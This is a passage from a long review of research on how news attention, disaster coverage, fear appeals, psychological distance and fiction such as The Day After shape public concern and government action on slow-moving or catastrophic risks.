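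The researchers explain this with a model in which people's total attention stays the same while the amount of material grows. People see more about a topic in a short time, so they lose interest and move on to the next one sooner. Citations of scientific papers did not speed up in the same way. Scientists may therefore take as long as ever to establish a danger, while public discussion of their findings ends within a day.

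The Twitter figures are a decade old, and a trending hashtag is a narrow measure of attention. Newspapers can return to a subject for years after it stops trending. Still, a campaigner who expects only a few hours of attention has a strong reason to look for a new development every week, though slow dangers rarely produce one.

### The StarLink case

Whether facts become news can depend on how they come out. US regulators had approved StarLink, a genetically modified maize, only for animal feed, for fear that it might cause allergic reactions in people. According to news reports that Nisbet and Huge cite, the US Environmental Protection Agency knew as early as 1997 that StarLink had got into human food. This didn't become news for three years. Interest groups had been complaining about the oversight of genetically modified crops since the early 1980s, with little effect.

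In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that ordinary groceries contained StarLink. He sent Taco Bell taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. He searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*, who had long worked as a general and political reporter. Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists, and the *Post* ran his story on page two on September 18. The story had a laboratory result, a product that readers had in their kitchens, and an accusation that regulators had failed.

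The *New York Times* did not cover the story until four days later, when Kraft Foods recalled the shells and the paper put the news on the front of its business section. Other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a historic peak but was still modest compared with attention to other science and food issues at the time.

In late December reporters revealed what the agency had known in 1997. Editors left the story mostly to business and science reporters, who wrote about the industry and its regulation. Political journalists could have treated it as a cover-up and asked who knew what and when. Bohlen's timing had also been unlucky, because the disputed presidential vote in Florida dominated political news that autumn. Polls found that Americans remained largely unconcerned about genetically modified crops, and regulators made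 only small changes.

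## Does news coverage change what governments do?

The *Washington Post*'s StarLink story came before the food recalls, but that doesn't prove it caused them. The laboratory result might have forced Kraft to act even if no newspaper had printed it. Most claims about the power of the press have this problem. A serious event gives journalists something to report and officials a reason to act, so coverage and government action can increase together even if officials ignore the news.

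Officials also influence what journalists cover. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Mermin, who found that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television networks decided to cover it. Yet people often cite the American intervention there in 1992 as proof that television drives foreign policy.

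### What news coverage does to voters' priorities

The classic study of agenda-setting, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), concerns voters rather than governments. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space or airtime each issue received from nine news sources, including local newspapers, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and the evening news on two television networks.

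The voters' priorities closely matched the coverage, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones (1 would be a perfect match). But the study compared only a few broad issues, such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, so one or two dominant subjects could account for much of the correlation. It also treated the voters as a group and did not check whether those who saw more news about an issue cared more about it.

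McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation could not prove the media had set the voters' agenda, because voters and journalists might both have been reacting to the Vietnam War and the riots. They thought this unlikely because few people see national politics at first hand. Their argument is weaker for crime or taxes, which people experience themselves, than for ozone loss or the behaviour of an AI system in a laboratory. Agenda-setting may therefore be strongest for dangers that people can't observe.

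Experiments have since provided better evidence. In the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television news edited to include more stories on a chosen problem, and viewers then rated that problem as more important. But a government can ignore an issue that voters consider important, so these experiments don't show whether coverage changes policy.

### Disasters that happen during the Olympics

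The best evidence that news coverage can change what governments do comes from American aid after natural disasters abroad. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. A year earlier, in a quieter week for news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later, the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

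Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10% of them on the evening news, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19%.

To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of a disaster's severity, researchers need something that changes coverage but has no other connection with the relief decision. Economists call this an instrumental variable. The Olympic Games are a good one because organisers set the dates years in advance, and an earthquake does no less damage during the Games. Suppose that disasters during the Games get less coverage and less relief. If the Games could only have reduced relief by taking up airtime, some victims must have lost relief because their disasters got less coverage.

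Their second instrument, "news pressure", was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson murder verdict in 1995, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

When the top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by about 4 percentage points, and the chance that it received relief fell by about 3. Dividing the second effect by the first gives an estimate of how coverage affects relief. By this estimate, about three of every four disasters that lost coverage because of other news also lost relief.

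During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 6. The number of disasters that lost relief for lack of coverage can't exceed the number that lost coverage, so this result shows how imprecise the estimates are. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, using both instruments and accounting for the numbers killed and affected. The standard error was about 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 18 points.

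The estimate applies only to disasters that television would cover in a quiet week and ignore in a busy one. The United States was certain to help after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, whatever was on television, and would not have helped after many minor floods even if they had been covered. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage was probably no more than 16 percentage points. Even so, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

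The Olympics and the Simpson trial could have distracted officials as well as journalists, so Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the four summer Games that had caused political disputes. The link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. When they left out the busiest third of each year for news, the estimated effect of coverage was similar, though less precise.

### Slow disasters get less coverage

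Television networks covered some kinds of disaster much more readily than others. The table shows how often they covered each kind and how often its victims received relief. The last column gives the number of deaths that would make each kind of disaster as likely to be covered as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, if other conditions were the same.

| Disaster | Share covered | Share receiving relief | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
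|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages comes from only 38 events and is very uncertain. But the general pattern fits what Olson and Rejeski found about news values, since a volcanic eruption happens on a particular day, unlike a famine. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in more recent news from 123 countries. Foreign media paid most attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less to floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

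Television's influence should not be overstated, however. The networks covered only 4% of droughts, yet the United States sent relief to 30% of them, a higher share than for earthquakes. Droughts killed far more people on average, and officials evidently learned about them in other ways. Coverage could still have helped the victims of droughts that received no relief.

A second natural experiment suggests that coverage also affects domestic politics. When a congressional district doesn't match the area a newspaper serves, the paper has less reason to report on that district's representative. Snyder and Strömberg used changes in district boundaries to study the effect in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*. Voters in areas with less coverage knew less about their representatives, who in turn did less for their constituents, and the areas received less federal money. This is evidence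 about the effects of steady local reporting, not of a burst of alarm.

Both experiments concern dangers that had already caused harm. An ambassador can declare a disaster within days and initially commit as little as $25,000, without requiring any domestic industry to change how it operates. By contrast, a law that limits emissions or restricts AI development needs a legislative majority and imposes costs on people who will fight it.

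### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Coverage of a disaster could still help prevent the next one if voters rewarded politicians for preparing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do this. They combined results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in more than 3,000 counties. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

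Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

From 1985 to 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, most of which went to firefighter grants intended mainly for terrorism preparedness.

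Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending would save $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar, within a single term. When they included savings in later terms, with deductions for interest and for the gradual wearing out of flood defences and other projects, the estimate rose to about $15 per dollar.

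The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably save less if the government had chosen the most urgent ones first. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the standard error for the effect on damage gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. But even $3 would be a good return, and the estimate counts only property and crops, so any lives saved would be a further benefit.

Healy and Malhotra looked for reasons why voters didn't reward spending on disaster preparedness. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. That might explain their indifference to preparedness, since a levee protects everyone but gives no one money directly. Forgetfulness was a poor explanation, because election-year spending won no more votes than spending over the previous three years. Healy and Malhotra suspected that the media played a part by showing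 rescues and ignoring flood planning, but they had no data on coverage to test this.

Politicians have even less incentive to act on distant risks. Voters in a county that floods every ten years remember the last flood and may live to see a new levee work, but a programme that prevents an asteroid impact will look like a waste of money.

### Do voters really not care about preparedness?

Later researchers have disputed the idea that voters don't value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that the public is more interested in funding it than legislators think. Both findings could be right, because people may support preparedness when asked but not know at election time whether their government has paid for any. In that case, politicians could win votes by telling people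 about the preparedness they have funded.

One American disaster-preparedness programme may have won votes for the party in power. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere between the 1996 and 2000 elections, but they warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The new Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. Participants credited the programme with limiting the damage.

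A disaster can also make voters care about preparedness for a while. In January 2005, Californian experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, supporters of a $4.1 billion bond for flood control cited Katrina in their ballot argument, and 64% of voters approved the bond. A majority in Los Angeles County voted for it, though most of the work would not protect the county.

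### How nuclear power lost its protectors

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how whole areas of policy change over decades. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

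They argue that a legislature can't follow every issue, so it leaves most to specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups. These specialists can keep control as long as the public has a favourable image of their subject and their opponents have nowhere else to take complaints. If the image turns bad, politicians outside the group take an interest. Opponents then look for a court, a state government or another committee that will listen to them.

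American nuclear power is an example of news coverage and government policy changing together. After the Second World War, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating the new industry, with a single joint committee to oversee it. Magazine coverage in the 1950s was mostly enthusiastic. During the 1960s, experts began to disagree in public about the safety of reactors, and environmental groups and local opponents took up their doubts. Coverage became more critical, and so did congressional hearings. Opponents challenged reactors in court and before state regulators. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later.

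The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 can't have started the decline in American reactor orders, which was already far advanced. Utilities had placed their last orders of the century in 1978, and they never finished any of the reactors they had ordered since 1974.

The press's contribution is harder to determine. Critical coverage grew along with disagreement among experts, so journalists may have been reporting a change that would have happened without them. Reactors were also becoming more expensive, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. The case shows that coverage, hearings and policy can change together after a long period of stability, but researchers can't use it to separate their effects, as they could use the Olympics for disaster relief.

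It also adds to Downs's account of what attention leaves behind. The first wave of enthusiasm for nuclear power left behind institutions that protected the industry for more than twenty years. A government that sets up an AI agency while excited about economic growth could likewise create one that protects the AI industry.

### Which disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the effects of disasters on American policy to learn why some of these focusing events led to new rules while others produced little more than hearings. An MIT OpenCourseWare reading note on his work contrasts oil spills with the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. A spill is visible and easy to understand, and it gives groups that already want change powerful pictures. The reactor accident involved a complicated technical failure and a danger that experts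 described in probabilities. It became a rallying cry only because the United States already had a strong anti-nuclear movement.

Kasperson and colleagues attributed stricter rules for reactors to the Three Mile Island accident, so the note's conclusion that the accident had no real effect on policy is too strong.

Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows the value of an organised group with a ready proposal. Seismologists and engineers had worked on earthquake safety for years and won a national programme in 1977. When an earthquake struck, they could go to Congress and argue for research and safer buildings. No comparable group worked on hurricanes when Birkland studied them, although hurricanes struck more often. Hearings after a hurricane were mostly about relief for victims.

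An LSE paper on New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 found that whether an event prompts action may depend heavily on earlier planning and on how well organised the government is. This fits Cairney's advice to have a solution ready before attention shifts, because officials dealing with an emergency have little time to think about long-term policy.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires something sudden, so it doesn't fit COVID-19 well, which lasted for years. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues therefore set out to refine the concept for long crises. A pandemic keeps public attention longer than an oil spill, but it also keeps officials busy with the emergency.

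A severe disaster may delay efforts to prevent future ones. *Defocusing disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) argues that disasters have two opposing effects on climate policy. They make people more worried about warming, which increases demand for laws to cut emissions. But they also destroy property that the government must help replace, which leaves less money and time for those laws. In the paper's economic model, the second effect can outweigh the first if the disaster is bad enough.

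Galanis and colleagues' main example is a series of windstorms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Concern about global warming rose most in the countries that suffered the greatest damage relative to their economies, yet the number of laws to limit warming increased least there. Luxembourg lost about 3% of its GDP and was the only country in the sample where the annual number of such laws did not rise. The evidence is thin because the sample is small and a count of laws gives a weak law the same weight as a strong one. Galanis and colleagues call the example an illustration rather than a definitive test.

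Other research also gives little support to the idea that extreme weather leads to climate laws. Galanis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rowan that found no significant relationship between climate disasters and policies to cut emissions. In another study they cite, Wappenhans and colleagues found that mainstream European parties did not pay more attention to the environment after extreme weather, and that Green parties did so only briefly.

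Even when a disaster leads to the right project, the work can take longer than the attention lasts. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a major project to improve the city's levees and expected to finish it in 1978. By the time Katrina hit 40 years later, the completion date had slipped to 2008.

### Publicity before the first disaster

Campaigners who warn of a danger that has not yet struck have no victims to show, and voters seldom reward the spending they want. They can still learn from past disasters. In the relief study, coverage had the greatest effect when officials could have decided either way. Publicity is therefore most likely to help once quieter work has brought officials close to agreeing, and campaigners should use it to ask for something officials can do soon. A new budget for tracking asteroids would be a better request than a treaty.

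Eisensee and Strömberg found that competition for airtime was unusually low in May and June and higher in September and November. Scientists can often choose when to publish a report, and they would do well to avoid the weeks around an election.

A run of similar events may attract more coverage than a single one. The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, which suggests that journalists don't immediately tire of a subject. If the same is true of near misses, a second minor accident could get more attention than the first, as long as reporters recognise that the two are related.

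Such an incident would help campaigners most if they already had a bill and people who could explain it to legislators, as the earthquake engineers did. The AI incidents of 2026 put campaigners in that position. Even if only disasters persuade governments, waiting for a larger incident would be risky, because the officials who would have to write the new rules might be too busy dealing with the damage.

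## Do people ignore these risks because they feel remote?

When people read about a future danger and do nothing, the usual explanation is that the danger feels remote, and the usual advice is to make it feel closer. Researchers have tested both ideas, but their results depend on what they measured. The same message often has different effects on what people believe about a danger, whether they pass the message on, and whether they spend money, time or effort acting on it.

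### Distance and abstract thinking

Environmental Psychology Groningen, a Dutch research group, uses "psychological distance" to mean a mental separation between oneself and other people, events or times. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman built construal-level theory around this idea. On their account, something can be distant because it is far off in time or space, likely to affect only people unlike oneself, or unlikely to happen. The more distant it is, the more abstractly people think about it. They might think of a flood forecast for 2070 as an environmental problem, for example, but think about sandbags if the flood is forecast for tonight.

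Reynolds (2024), writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that campaigners often use messages meant to make climate change feel local and immediate. The reasoning, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), is that pictures of threatened animals most people have never encountered make the crisis seem distant.

The advice to make people think concretely about a distant danger goes further than the theory supports. Abstract thinking draws attention to aims and values, and concrete thinking to practical difficulties. A voter might therefore find it easier to support a carbon tax that starts in ten years than one that starts next week. A campaign that makes people think concretely about the danger may also make them think concretely about the cost of preventing it.

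### Do most people see climate change as distant?

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence that distance deserves its prominence as an explanation for inaction on climate change. They cite opinion polls in which most people say that climate change is happening now and close by. They also found that people who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that attempts to make it feel closer don't reliably lead to more action.

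The polls are strong evidence about when people think climate change takes effect, but weaker evidence about whether they feel personally in danger. Gallup's figures show that many Americans who think the effects of warming have begun don't expect a serious threat to themselves. People can also tell a pollster that climate change is happening now and still rarely think about it. Construal-level theory is about how people picture an event, which a question about dates can't measure.

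The finding on action does more to undermine the usual advice to make the problem feel closer. If distance were the main obstacle, people who felt close to the problem should do more about it. Van Valkengoed and colleagues warn that policymakers who assume distance is the main obstacle may design ineffective campaigns. Van Valkengoed also told Grist that the myth of a public unconcerned about a distant problem could help explain why people underestimate how much others care. Politicians who believe the myth might hesitate to pass laws that most voters would support. Her suggestion is plausible but still a hypothesis.

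Findings about climate change may also apply poorly to other dangers. Campaigners can use a local fire or flood to make climate change seem closer, but they have no similar event for asteroids. The review can't establish whether people neglect asteroids because asteroids seem remote, and an honest campaign could do little to make them seem closer.

### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

A catastrophe can also be hard to care about because of its size. In 1992 the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans how much their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

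| Birds saved | Average payment offered | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only $8. Nobody would expect the last group to offer $8,000, or four cents a bird, since households have limited money and the hundred-thousandth bird may matter less to them than the first. Psychologists call such a weak response to the number of birds scope insensitivity. Daniel Kahneman's explanation was that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and offer a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel.

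The questionnaire may have exaggerated the effect because it also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. The offers were also hypothetical, so they are better evidence about attitudes than about actions that require sacrifice.

Paul Slovic argues that compassion doesn't increase in proportion to the number of victims and may even decrease as the number grows, an effect he calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 experiment, Slovic and colleagues described a water programme that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp. People valued it more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion saved, which was 41% in the small camp and less than 2% in the large one.

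Slovic also worked on a well-known study of real donations. People who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 when they read about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. Charities have relied on this finding for years, but a much larger replication in 2023 found no sign of the effect. The evidence that large numbers leave people unmoved is therefore stronger for what people say than for how much they donate.

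### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

If people respond to proportions, a catastrophe that kills 100% of humanity should stand out from all others. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment that they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
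- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% to 100% dead. Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was much worse, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future. He expected most people to disagree, and only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample thought the step to extinction was worse.

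To find out why, the researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question. The table shows the share of each group who thought the step to extinction was worse.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
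| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues included zebras and sterility because they expected people to feel less strongly about immediate victims in those cases. Both changes raised the share in Britain, but the result for sterility in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder, which doubled the share in both countries, simply pointed out that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, whereas extinction would leave no future.

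The majority answer doesn't show scope insensitivity. In a world of eight billion people, the first 80% of deaths number 6.4 billion and the last 20% only 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the dead should consider the first 80% worse. The answer changes when future people count. On Posner's figures of six billion people alive and six billion still to come, a catastrophe that killed 80% of the living would take 4.8 billion lives. Killing everyone else would take another 1.2 billion lives and prevent the six billion future ones, a loss of 7.2 billion in all.

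A survey can't answer the moral question of whether the loss of people who would never exist is bad in this way. But since a short reminder changed so many answers, many people seem to have left the future out because they hadn't thought of it. Some may also have taken the reminder as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

The people devoted to reducing existential risk came mostly from the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most useful ways to do good. Only 65 of the people in this group answered the final question. Their answers suggest that people who work to prevent extinction tend to judge it uniquely bad. They may have taken up the work because they already held this view, or they may have learned the argument for it from colleagues afterwards.

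### Likely enough to worry about, but not the top priority

People could still neglect human extinction if they thought it had almost no chance of happening, but Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that most don't think this. The median American put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. These were small online samples, and the answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In an earlier study, only 3.1% of people expected extinction within 100 years.

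When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When they asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Gallup's questions show the same gap between worry and salience for climate change.

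The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it deserved to be the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold by first asking people the same question about a risk to a city of one million, to show how much larger the loss of all humanity would be. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than before.

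A short course on expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, also failed to change people's priorities, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. They may care more about people who are suffering now, or doubt that money spent on preventing extinction would achieve much, and neither attitude is a mistake about numbers.

In the American survey, 92% said humanity could reduce the danger at least slightly. Another sample rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, but typical citizens' ability at only 3.0, which matters for any attempt to frighten citizens into acting.

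### When fear is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

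People who are confident on both points try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. Those who aren't try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the threat or, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes, react against the message.

A homeowner who is frightened of radon can buy a test and ventilate the cellar, but a person frightened of an asteroid can't do anything comparable. According to the model, frightening people about most known but distant risks should be useless or counterproductive unless campaigners also give them something effective to do.

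### What 248 samples show about fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

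The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could act or that the action would work, and 0.21 when it did not. This assurance matters, as Witte's model predicts, but fear was still somewhat effective without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Raising fear from moderate to high made no difference on average, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison and the estimate is imprecise.

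Messages that stressed only a danger's severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no statistically clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the recipient's own risk did change behaviour. One of these, about breast cancer, gave the number of women who develop the disease and added "You also run that risk!" This gives some support for making a danger feel personal, although the climate research gives little support for making it feel near.

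Fear also worked better when campaigners asked for a single act, such as a vaccination (0.43), than when they asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.21).

Most of this research concerned people's own health, and researchers usually measured the effect on the same day. A person who intends to get vaccinated when asked in the laboratory may never make an appointment. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a later review of 54 articles, found that fear had more effect on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study in that review recorded what people did, and it found that adding fear to a flipchart made no difference to how many got a tetanus vaccine.

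Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports Gerjo Kok and colleagues' view that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Other critics prefer messages about the benefits of acting. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies in which such messages were more persuasive than messages about losses in encouraging people to prevent infectious disease. Both sides could be partly right, because a fear appeal can be better than no message and still worse than one about benefits.

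### A gloomy message in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One of the 11 tried to reduce psychological distance. Americans in this group, for example, read about a record heatwave in North America and two recent hurricanes, then wrote about how climate change would affect them and their community. Another group read scientific facts about the effects of climate change, presented in a "doom and gloom" style.

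The researchers measured belief with four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", which people rated for accuracy from 0 to 100. They measured sharing by asking whether people would post a message about the benefits of eating less meat and dairy. They left out the one-third of participants who didn't use social media.

To measure whether people would act when it took effort, researchers gave them a tedious task. Each page contained 60 numbers, and people had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page someone completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. About half the participants completed all eight.

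| Outcome | Most effective approach | Its effect | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points out of 100 | Smaller than 2.3 points |
| Willingness to share | The gloomy message | +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | None beat the control group | – | Appeared to reduce it |

Making climate change feel closer also appeared to reduce tree planting. It had the largest effect on belief, but the gain was only 2.3 points. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for improvement and is consistent with van Valkengoed's claim that most people are already convinced.

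The researchers also measured support for climate policies, which is closer to belief than to action that takes effort. Support rose most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter for a child to read around 2055 about their efforts to protect the planet, but this exercise too appeared to reduce tree planting.

Tree planting may have fallen because people were tired or short of time when they reached the number task, since the approaches that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, some of the negative effects remained, but five other approaches seemed to increase planting. They chose this adjustment after seeing the results, so it is suggestive at best.

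### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

The fear research found no circumstances in which fear backfired, but gloom seemed to reduce effort in the climate experiment. These findings appear to contradict each other partly because the studies measured different things. The average of 0.29 in the fear research combines attitudes and intentions with behaviour, and the gloomy message also did well on sharing, the easiest thing the climate researchers asked people to do. Fear could also help on average in health studies and still reduce effort in one particular task.

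The actions also differed. A vaccination protects the person who gets it, and one visit may be enough. The researchers estimate that a tree absorbs 10 to 40 kg of carbon dioxide each year, so eight grown trees would absorb at most 320 kg, less than a tenth of an average person's annual emissions. Someone who has just read about wildfires and food shortages could reasonably wonder whether planting them was worth the effort. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a feeling of futility may explain the result, which would fit Witte's model.

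However, their own experiment offers little support for that explanation. One approach was to tell people about successful collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, so that they would feel they could change things. This didn't increase tree planting, even after the adjustment for time. Either the message failed to convince people that they could make a difference, or it convinced them that they could do so by protesting, and they saw no connection with sorting numbers to plant trees.

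Neither study measured the demanding actions that matter most for distant catastrophes, such as changing one's vote, joining a campaign or accepting a higher tax. Judging by the health research, campaigners should ask for one specific act and explain why it might work. For a danger that only governments can reduce, the act could be writing to a legislator about a bill due for a vote. The explanation matters because people who rate a typical citizen's influence at 3 out of 7 will need a good reason to write.

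Campaigners also need to check who responds and how. The gloomy message was the best of the 11 approaches if judged by shares alone. It made even people who generally didn't believe in climate change more willing to share information about it, but it appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief.

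## Do fiction and satire change opinion or policy?

Most messages used in research on fear take only a few minutes to read. A film can hold people's attention for two hours and show them scenes no reporter can photograph, such as an American city after a nuclear attack. It could affect policy by changing the minds of millions of voters or by alarming one person in office. Surveys can show whether public opinion changed, but historians have to rely on diaries, memoirs and government papers to find out whether a film influenced a president.

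### A hundred million people watch a nuclear war

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, which follows people around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the film's audience at about 100 million, the largest for a television film up to that time.

The Day After, ABC's 1983 television film about nuclear war, was apolitical according to its makers. They had turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call President Reagan a liar, referring to the administration's claims that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. One defence official had said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to go around.

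Activists who wanted the superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals treated the broadcast as free advertising. They organised viewing parties and wrote a manual for local members whom reporters might interview. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives feared the film would frighten the public into supporting disarmament. The audience was tens of millions larger than anyone had expected, which Overpeck attributes partly to this dispute.

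*The Day After* did not have the effects that people had hoped for or feared. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) reported on random telephone surveys of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some conducted before the film and some after it. They found that the film had not transformed views on weapons and nuclear war by the end of the evening. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

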